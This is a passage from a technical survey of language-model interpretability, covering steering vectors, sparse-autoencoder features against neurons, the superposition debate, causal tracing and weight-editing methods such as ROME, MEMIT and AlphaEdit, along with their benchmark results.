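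Hewitt anticipates the objection that these vectors are unnatural. Gradient descent searched for vectors with exactly this odd behavior, so they may have nothing to do with the concepts the model normally uses. Hewitt argues that averages of activations are strange objects too, and sees no reason to regard them or autoencoder features as more natural. Hewitt adds that learned vectors steer better and do less damage to the text. In Hewitt's view, anyone who thinks the distinction is crucial should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist.

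Good steering performance does not answer the objection, because a vector can steer very well by creating activations that no input would produce. But difference-of-means steering has the same weakness, since adding several times an average difference can also push activations far outside their usual range. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be linear. The experiments don't show how common the others are, but they show that a vector's success at one strength is weak evidence of how it will behave at another strength or in combination with other vectors, so researchers have to test each case.

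### Does the model use the direction?

A successful steering experiment shows that adding a direction is *sufficient* for an effect, but not that the model uses that direction when nobody is steering it. Many directions can have the same effect. For example, if later layers do not depend on the third number in an activation, adding (2, 0, 0) or (2, 0, 7) produces the same text, so we can't tell from the text which one, if either, the model normally uses. To test whether the model uses a direction, researchers have to remove it from the activations on ordinary inputs, as in ablation.

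In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla compared steering vectors with a model's learned features. If a steering vector captures how the model represents a concept, a sparse autoencoder should break the vector down into features that include the one for that concept. Shukla tested 950 concepts from AxBench and a set of security topics, with four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The right feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, and no combination of method and layer did significantly better than chance.

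This fits the view that steering vectors can work without matching the model's own representation. Another possible explanation is that the features' descriptions are wrong, which would make a correct match look like a failure. Jørgensen and Hansen got much better steering from sparse autoencoders after replacing the automatic descriptions with labels based on forum tags.

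## Choosing the units: learned features or the model's own neurons

Shukla's comparison used sparse autoencoder features as the standard for judging steering vectors. Researchers disagree about whether features should be the standard, and in 2026 several argued for going back to the model's own neurons.

Researchers had moved away from neurons because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In 2023, Anthropic described one neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in a well-known vision model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a model spreads each concept across many neurons. Researchers therefore looked for a way to find directions without listing the concepts in advance.

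### Learning a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions without labels. Its encoder converts an activation x into a long list of feature values, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

f_i = ReLU(e_i·x + b_i)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Here e_i and b_i are the encoder's weights and constant for feature i, d_i is the feature's direction, and b is one more constant. F is the number of features, usually much larger than the number of entries in x. Training adjusts everything except F to minimize this loss, averaged over a large collection of activations:

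loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty whose weight λ researchers choose. The penalty includes the length of each direction because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every feature value and doubling every direction.

Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) for "bridge", (0, 1) for "San Francisco" and (0.6, 0.8) for "Golden Gate Bridge". The activation (3, 4) can be written as three units of "bridge" plus four of "San Francisco", with a penalty of 7λ, or as five units of "Golden Gate Bridge", with a penalty of 5λ. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, so training favors the single feature, which has the lower penalty. The result is easy to read, but the "bridge" feature is now zero on text about the Golden Gate Bridge.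 Researchers call this absorption, and Arora and colleagues list it as a drawback of learned features.

Anthropic's 2023 study split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In a blind comparison, a person rated the features as much more interpretable than the neurons.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

The next year, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic was then selling (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). They trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a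 sample of 10 million tokens.

An autoencoder's features come without labels, so researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly, write a description, and check it against a wider sample. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of a feature on a scale from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). Their best-known feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to mentions in other languages and to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder on text alone.

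The Golden Gate Bridge feature also activated, more weakly, on other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the feature's activations have nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge, so naming it after its strongest examples gives "a false sense of security". Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the strongest activations have the most effect on the model. They had more trouble measuring how often a feature stays off when the text is about its concept.

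To test whether a feature affects the output, researchers clamp it, which means holding its value at a chosen number c while the model runs:

h_clamped = h + (c − f_i)d_i

Clamping the bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put a public version of this experiment, *Golden Gate Claude*, online for 24 hours in May 2024. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

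Two features for computer code are better evidence that a dictionary can capture something abstract. One was active when a variable was misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, C or Scheme, but not when the same misspelling appeared in an English sentence. It also responded to other coding errors, such as division by zero. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the fault.

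The other feature responded to functions that add numbers, including those that did so only by calling another function. Clamping this feature on made the model output 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

Templeton and colleagues based their descriptions on where the features were active, then predicted what would happen in texts where the features were inactive. The predictions held, which is good evidence that the descriptions fit. But clamping a feature to five or ten times its maximum is a form of steering, so it does not show that the model normally relies on the feature.

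### Features in image generators

Researchers also trained autoencoders on image generators. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that needs one to four denoising steps. They chose 4 of the 11 blocks in which the prompt enters through cross-attention, and trained autoencoders on what each block adds to the image's residual stream. They used 1.5 million prompts, which gave 384 million activations per block because each image has a 16 by 16 grid of positions. These autoencoders enforce sparsity by keeping only the k largest feature values at each position, instead of using a penalty. The best version had 5,120 features and kept 160 at each position.

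Because each position has its own activation, a user can paint a feature onto part of a picture:

Δ′ = Δ + A·d

Δ is the block's update at one position, d is the feature's direction, and A is the feature's strength at that position and is zero outside the painted area. The features came from one-step generation but also worked in SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and in the ordinary SDXL model.

Adding a feature takes more care in ordinary SDXL because it uses classifier-free guidance, which combines a prediction made with the prompt and one made without it. Suppose a feature shifts a number in each prediction by 1, and the guidance strength λ is 2. Adding the feature to both predictions changes the result by −1 + 2 = 1, so the guidance does not amplify it. Surkov and colleagues instead add the feature to the prediction made with the prompt and subtract it from the one made without it, which changes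 the result by 1 + 2 = 3.

Surkov and colleagues measured the effect of features by transferring them between pictures. In one example, they generated two pictures from the same starting noise, prompting for a cute little pig in one and a cute little bunny in the other. A separate vision model outlined both animals. They then removed some of one animal's features from its outline and added some of the other's, and the new picture showed traits of both. Across nine kinds of edit, they compared how closely the result matched the new prompt with how much it differed from the original picture. Features did better than neurons, and better than swapping whole activations inside the outlines, in every category except deleting objects. Deletion often failed because the object moved to another part of the picture.

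The three blocks with a clear role seem to specialize in composition, local detail, and color and style. Edits to material, color, background and style mostly used features from the color and style block, while edits to objects mostly used features from the detail block. Features from the composition block had large effects when people painted them by hand, but the automatic procedure rarely chose them, possibly because the paired prompts already produced similar layouts. Swapping whole activations was also "highly effective". As Surkov and colleagues transferred more features, their results approached those of a full swap, apart from the error the autoencoder introduces. The advantage of using features is therefore finer control over what changes.

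Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, used the same approach to stop a diffusion model from producing a concept. They trained an autoencoder without labels on activations taken after cross-attention, then changed the features tied to the unwanted concept each time the model ran. SAeUron had the best results yet on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for removing styles and objects from image generators, and could remove several concepts one after another. It slows generation by about 10%. It could also remove some concepts missing from the autoencoder's training data, but less accurately.

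The autoencoder may spread one concept over several features. *SAEmnesia* (2025) points out that removing the concept then takes more computation, and proposes training the autoencoder with labels so that each concept has its own feature.

### Doubts about the dictionaries

An autoencoder's reconstruction is never exact, and the missing part affects the model's predictions. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing the activations at one layer with the best reconstructions then available. The language model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This was hard to see in papers because they tended to report prediction error on a linear scale. Reducing the error from 2.0 to 1.5 takes far more training than reducing it from 5.0 to 4.5, so a small increase in an already low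 error can undo the benefit of a lot of training.

Features can also score well on the metrics researchers use to judge them even when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models of many sizes and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the random copies produced similar scores for reconstruction and for how well automatic descriptions fitted the features. A random network's activations still depend on the words it receives, so some features can respond to one particular word, which makes them easy to describe.

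Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks and separate measures of how abstract a feature is. Their result weakens the evidence from average scores more than the evidence for particular features. For example, a random network is unlikely to contain a feature that tracks addition from one function to another and changes the answer when clamped.

The loss also doesn't always have a single best solution. If activations were spread evenly over all directions in a plane, rotating the dictionary would leave the loss unchanged, so the random initial weights would determine which dictionary training produced. Real activations have more structure, and Anthropic reported in 2023 that its features were largely universal between different models. But two training runs on the same model can still produce different dictionaries, so a feature that appears in only one of them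 is weak evidence about how the model works.

The most practical test of sparse dictionaries is to compare them with simpler methods. According to Arora and colleagues, methods trained on labeled examples often outperform sparse dictionaries, as they did on AxBench.

### Circuits made of neurons

These problems matter more if neurons are a workable alternative, and Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons underrated them. Earlier work compared features with the individual entries of the vector that a layer of neurons adds to the residual stream, which have no special meaning, instead of with the neurons' own values. For verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using the neurons' values made the necessary circuit (the set of components that together produce the behavior) about 100 times smaller.

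They also used a better way to pick the neurons. For a sentence x and an altered sentence x′ with a different subject, they estimate the importance of a neuron with value v as

importance = (v(x) − v(x′)) × (change in the answer's score per unit of v)

They calculate the second factor in a copy of the model that replaces curved operations with straight-line approximations, then test the chosen neurons in the original model. With this method, circuits made of neurons were as small as circuits made of features.

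Arora and colleagues then traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing any group except "state" changed the top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. On a set of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

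The count of 257 depends on a threshold. Arora and colleagues kept neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely next tokens, and excluded 12 by hand. They also chose the 23 by hand. The steering results are firmer evidence than either count, although the researchers picked the steering strength for each group from a range.

### From what makes a neuron fire to what it adds

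Most earlier studies judged neurons by the inputs that activate them. Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what a neuron contributes, which is always a multiple of its fixed outgoing vector.

To interpret this vector, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to find the words that it makes more likely. This can show that a neuron has a single effect even when its inputs look unrelated. For example, one neuron adds "John" for both the password-cracking tool and the Gospel writer, but an automatic description of when it fires does not mention John at all.

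In many current models, a neuron's value can be negative. The neuron then subtracts its vector, which has the opposite effect of adding it. Researchers therefore often describe the two signs, or poles, of a neuron separately.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still fire on many unrelated inputs at different times, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to a single concept. The figure also depends on the sample and on what counts as unrelated. They also found that a neuron's outgoing vector keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to another layer, so researchers can compare neurons across most of the model.

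### The dispute over superposition

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, went further in October 2026 and argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition itself. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped to find the most famous example, a circuit in the vision model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The original interpretation was that the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to recover. But no later neuron reads that combination, according to the essay, and nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.

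Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% were after the network was retrained with an improved design, at the same size and on the same data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had separate ones. Under superposition, each neuron in a smaller network should instead have responded to more unrelated things.

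On this account, most of the remaining jumble comes from neurons that began by detecting one thing and expanded to related things. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron would think it detected two unrelated things.

Neurons in modern language models also look more interpretable than those in older ones. In 2023, the median neuron in Anthropic's small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function and another 7% have two related functions, leaving 2–4% that nobody yet understands. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one function. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly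 to steam engines and to other voyages. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and its result for a vision model does not establish that the same is true of language models.

Tigges and other colleagues of Cammarata supplied more systematic evidence a month later. They identified each neuron's roles by grouping its strong activations according to the neurons that cause them and the later neurons that use them. Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had only one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Using only a description, a judge model could distinguish a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy comparison, since most random text has nothing to do with the neuron.

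Two harder tests are more convincing. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values that a model guessed from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. They also used descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These results mainly concern the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's values, which have most of the influence on later layers. Critics objected to the same restriction in the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Tigges and colleagues can answer that objection, because removing the weakest 92.2% of activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

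Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, while one shared expert handles every token. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert intact and did not count it in their 7.8% figure. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is counted. Bushnaq's warning about small increases in prediction error also applies to the 7.8% figure.

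The same post reports tests of 23 open models, which measured how many neurons each one needs per token to keep the increase in error within 2.9%:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

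Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them, so sparse activity in this sense does not make a large model simple. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the model gets larger. This doesn't refute Cammarata's 90% figure, which is about what neurons mean, not how many are needed at once.

The choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents the Goodfire results came from, and suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Descriptions that fit ordinary text may fail on these inputs, and unexpected behavior is one of the main reasons to study a model's internals.

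### What learned features still offer

Templeton and colleagues compared features with neurons directly. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the autoencoder was not just rediscovering neurons. A random sample of 100 features was also easier for Claude 3 Opus to describe than a random sample of 100 neurons. But in this comparison, the researchers judged neurons by what makes them fire, a practice Shone and Dunlap reject.

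The SDXL Turbo experiments avoid part of that problem because they measured changes in pictures. Features outperformed neurons in eight of nine categories, even though each block had 51,200 neurons and only 5,120 features. However, Surkov and colleagues selected the neurons by how active they were, and neurons selected by their contributions might have done better.

A better argument for features is that circuits made of neurons are large. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better ways to group them. A feature is one way to do this, since a single direction can combine the output of many neurons. Autoencoders also work on activations that have no neurons of their own, such as the residual stream and attention outputs.

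Neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested them on practical tasks, including a study of models after unlearning. Steering with a neuron's outgoing vector worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labeled examples. A trained classifier is therefore often the better detector for a concept that people can already label. Neurons and learned features are most useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label.

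## Rewriting facts in a language model's weights

Steering and clamping work only while someone applies them, so developers have to change a model's weights to correct an outdated fact in every copy. Shone and Dunlap found that a fact usually depends on many neurons, but one update to a single matrix can adjust every neuron in a layer at once. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) searched for the place where the model recalls facts, then used such an update to rewrite individual facts.

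### Causal tracing

Their search method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. It takes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle", and compares three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer, which usually makes the answer wrong.
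3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer.

The importance of that activation is

effect = P(right answer in restored run) − P(right answer in corrupted run)

Meng and colleagues applied this to 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, gets right. They report that the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a loss of about 18.5 percentage points. The table shows how much of that loss they could recover.

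| What they restored | Where | Average recovery, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The residual stream at one layer | Last token of the subject, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten neighboring feed-forward layers | Last token of the subject, around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten neighboring attention layers | Last token of the subject | 1.6 |
| Ten neighboring attention layers | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | 8.0 |

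A feed-forward layer is the half of a layer that contains the neurons. Restoring only one feed-forward or attention layer did almost nothing, so the method identifies a band of layers rather than a single one. The last row is unsurprising, because the answer has to reach the final token before the model can output it. The large effect at the end of the subject's name was the new finding.

In a further test, Meng and colleagues froze the feed-forward layers at their corrupted values while restoring a state. States in the early layers then lost their effect, while states in later layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead did not produce this difference. The researchers concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the last token. They also conjectured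 that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

To test this idea, they treated a feed-forward layer as a store that returns a value for each key. The key k is the list of the neurons' activations at one token. The columns of the matrix W are the neurons' outgoing vectors, and the value Wk is what the layer adds to the residual stream. These keys and values are different from those in attention. To change a fact, the editor has to make the subject's key return a different value.

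Suppose the columns of a matrix K are all the keys the layer has to handle, and the columns of V are their values. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) looks for a new matrix W′ that returns the new value v for the key k exactly, while keeping the total squared error ‖W′K − V‖² as small as possible. The solution is

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- W is the old matrix and W′ the edited one.
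- k is the key for the subject, and v is the value it should return.
- C = KKᵀ summarizes which directions the layer's keys usually take. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text.
- L is the difference between the new value and the old one, scaled so that W′k equals v.

The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying the column L by the row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ gives a rank-one matrix, in which every column is a multiple of L. Each neuron's outgoing vector therefore shifts by a different multiple of L.

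To get k, the researchers put short random texts before the subject's name and average the neurons' values at the name's last token. They then search by gradient descent for the v that makes the new answer most probable when the layer outputs v at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still represents the subject as the same kind of thing.

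Take the smallest possible case, in which W and C are both the identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 2). The old value was Wk = (1, 0), so L = (−1, 2). The edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (2, 1), and it returns these values:

| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 2) |

The key (0, 1) is at right angles to the edited one and keeps its value. But (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the edited key, and now returns exactly the value meant for the edited subject. In general, the output for any other key q changes by L times the dot product of C⁻¹k with q. If q belongs to a similar subject, the edit can change that subject's output too. The matrix C makes these unwanted changes smaller along directions that many keys share, but larger along rarer ones.

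Meng and colleagues measured this spillover with CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. For each edit, they checked whether the new answer became more probable than the old one, whether this also held for paraphrases, and whether similar subjects kept their own answers. These are the percentages for GPT-2 XL:

| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects keep their answers |
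|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After ROME's edit, the model described Curie as a physician but still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the inserted facts than text from limited fine-tuning, though somewhat less fluent.

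### Finding a fact and choosing where to edit

ROME worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, where causal tracing had found the largest average effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts. But the two results agree only on average across facts, which could happen even if tracing gave no useful information about any individual fact. If tracing is informative about individual facts, and it places one at layer 5 and another at layer 17, then editing each at its own layer should work better than editing both at the same layer.

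Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They applied ROME at nine different layers and scored each edit by

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. Raising it from 20% to 80% scores 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

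ROME's average score was above 96% of the maximum at every layer tested except the last, so failed edits at the last layer probably account for much of the 94.7%, and tracing had little variation left to explain. But the result also held for paraphrases, for effects on similar subjects, and for other editing methods. Hase and colleagues then tried tasks that should suit tracing better, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In the task most like tracing, they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, and tracing still explained only about 3% more of the variation than the layer did.

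The experiment refutes the assumption that an editor should change a fact at the layer where tracing finds it. It also weakens a common argument that a successful edit confirms where a fact was stored, because ROME succeeds at layers where tracing finds little evidence of the fact.

Tracing results can still be right about activations. Tracing measures where information about the answer travels while the model runs, whereas editing requires knowing where a change to the weights will alter the answer. Hase and colleagues propose roughly this explanation: since every layer adds to the same residual stream, a strong enough addition at one layer may outweigh what the others contribute. They also credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, which is on average a better target for ROME than other tokens.

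The average tracing pattern does not hold for every prompt. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran causal tracing and could not separate an early site from a late one on grammatical prompts or for many individual facts. They also tested an older method that edits a handful of "knowledge neurons". In the language model BERT, they found one neuron linked to "this" and "that" and another linked to "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons shifted the probabilities of many related words, but reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a right and a wrong word.

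Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing but reject their broader suggestion that understanding a model's mechanism may not help with editing it. They argue that researchers have studied too little of the mechanism, and that better editing will require an account of the whole circuit, including attention. They did not build an editor based on such an account, so this remains a proposal.

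### Facts that should change along with the edit

An edited model often fails to make inferences from a new fact that a person would make easily, such as knowing which country a friend lives in after learning that the friend has moved to Rome. Meng and colleagues had already noted that ROME works in only one direction, so changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle".

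Niu and colleagues tested whether editing a statement about a capital city also changed the reversed statement. On GPT-2 XL, ROME changed the targeted statement in at least 96% of cases, but the reversed statement in only about 24–25%. On LLaMA-2 7B, the reversed statement changed in about 33% of cases. They also edited people's fields of work and checked whether the model changed their occupations to match. For example, if someone's field was changed from philosophy to linguistics, the model should call them a linguist. The occupation matched the new field in 52% of cases on GPT-2 XL and 58% on LLaMA-2 7B. In one example, ROME made the model recommend a lawyer for a "toothache", but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

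Some reversals have no single right answer. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, the model still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", which the edit had not ruled out. The continuation "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" is a clearer failure because it contradicts the edit.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) presents RippleEdits, a benchmark built from thousands of edits and the facts connected to them. In the paper's example, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

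| Test | What the edited model should do |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Name Prince as a sibling of Carminowe |
| Composition with the new answer | Give Carminowe's profession when asked about the professions of Prince's siblings |
| Composition with another subject | Name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince |
| Alias | Name Carminowe as a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson |
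| Preservation | Still name Tyka Nelson as Prince's sibling |
| Other relations | Give the same answer as before about Prince's mother |

The test included only edits that had succeeded, and only questions about connected facts that the model could answer beforehand. Even so, the average accuracy of ROME and two other editing methods ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the type of edit. The methods handled aliases well. Logical generalization was much harder when the subject was famous. ROME's accuracy on it with GPT-J was 53.8% for edits to randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because a famous subject has many more connected facts.

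Cohen and colleagues found that when an edit failed to update a connected fact, the model usually no longer gave the old answer. With ROME on GPT-2, the old answer remained in only 27% of the failures they sampled. In the rest, the model avoided answering or gave a wrong or unrelated answer. So an edit that affects a connected fact often damages it instead of updating it.

They also tried leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On average, this scored more than 10 points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher on LLaMA, so the models could reason from a changed fact better than the weight edits allowed. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to extend an edit to the facts that follow from it, and describes logical generalization as the most challenging kind of ripple effect.

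### Realistic questions

The tests so far mostly compare the probabilities of two answers or look for the right name somewhere in a short output. In ordinary use, the model has to write the answer itself and then stop. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used six editors to correct Llama-2-7b-chat's wrong answers to questions such as whom the photographer Grete Stern married. The edited models averaged about 96% correct on conventional tests but 38.5% under realistic conditions. The 38.5% average includes two methods that store new facts in added components and did very badly under those conditions. ROME's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 58.5%.

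Yang and colleagues traced the gap to four habits in earlier tests:

- Researchers asked the edited question in exactly the words they had used for the edit, without the instructions that normally accompany a question.
- They fed the model the right answer as it went along. If the answer was "Horacio Coppola" and the model wrote something else first, the test replaced it with "Horacio" before asking for the next word.
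- They cut the output off at the length of the right answer.
- They gave partial credit for matching words.

The third habit, cutting the model's answer to the length of the right one, accounted for much of the inflation in scores. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends, answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Cutting that answer short leaves "April 1st", which counts as correct. In a controlled comparison on Llama-3-8B, ROME scored 95.4% when the test cut the answers short and 47.8% when the model had to stop by itself. For a fine-tuning method, the same change lowered the score from 100% to 20.2%. These models had the new fact in some sense, but went on to repeat it, contradict it or drift off topic. Adding ordinary task instructions helped them stop and raised ROME's score to 55.6%.

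### From one edit to thousands

ROME edits one fact at a time, and its inventors meant it as a research tool. Applying it repeatedly breaks the model. After Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence, ROME's accuracy under realistic conditions was about 0.1% on all three models they tested. Each update is small, but later edits disturb earlier ones and everything else stored in the matrix.

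MEMIT, a successor from Meng and a largely overlapping team, inserts many facts together and spreads the change over several layers. It also gives up ROME's demand that each new fact fit exactly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write its goal in a general form:

loss = λ₁‖W′K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖W′K₀ − V₀‖²

K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ those of the knowledge to keep. The two λs set the priorities. Minimizing the loss gives

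W′ = W + λ₁(V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(λ₁K₁K₁ᵀ + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

In the small example, with K₀K₀ᵀ equal to the identity and both λs equal to 1, the key (1, 0) now returns (0.5, 1), halfway between its old value and the new one. Raising λ₁ to 9 gives (0.1, 1.8). As λ₁ grows without limit, the edit becomes exact and the method turns into ROME.

The opposite extreme, in which protecting old knowledge takes absolute priority, leads to AlphaEdit. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, allow only changes that have no effect on the preserved keys. They compute a projection matrix P for which PK₀ = 0 and multiply every update Δ by it, so that

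(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

If the only preserved key in the example is (0.6, 0.8), the one that ROME damaged, then P has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). Ignoring a term that AlphaEdit adds to keep updates small, the edited matrix returns (0, 2) for the key (1, 0), as intended, and still returns (0.6, 0.8) for the protected key. But the key (0, 1), which ROME had left alone, now returns (0.75, −0.5), because the guarantee covers only the keys in the sample. In practice, researchers estimate K₀ from about 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. They also treat directions that these keys barely use as unused, so the protection is approximate even for the sample.

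Fang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3 8B after 2,000 CounterFact edits. The figures are again percentages.

| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects keep their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

Each test compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would score around 50%. The ROME and MEMIT scores are therefore much worse than they look. AlphaEdit is far better, although its score on similar subjects still fell by more than 20 points. Its advantage also depends on the model, since MEMIT changed 98.6% of the edited statements when applied to GPT-J.

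Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced these main scores and then made more edits. Performance stayed high up to about 3,000 edits. At 5,000, the share of edited statements for which the new answer was more probable than the old one had fallen to 48–49% on all four models, about the same as guessing. By 10,000 edits, the share had risen to 97.8% on GPT-J and 69.4% on Llama 3 8B, but stayed near 48% on the other two models. Suresh and Hariharan could not say whether GPT-J's recovery was real or came from the way they measured it.

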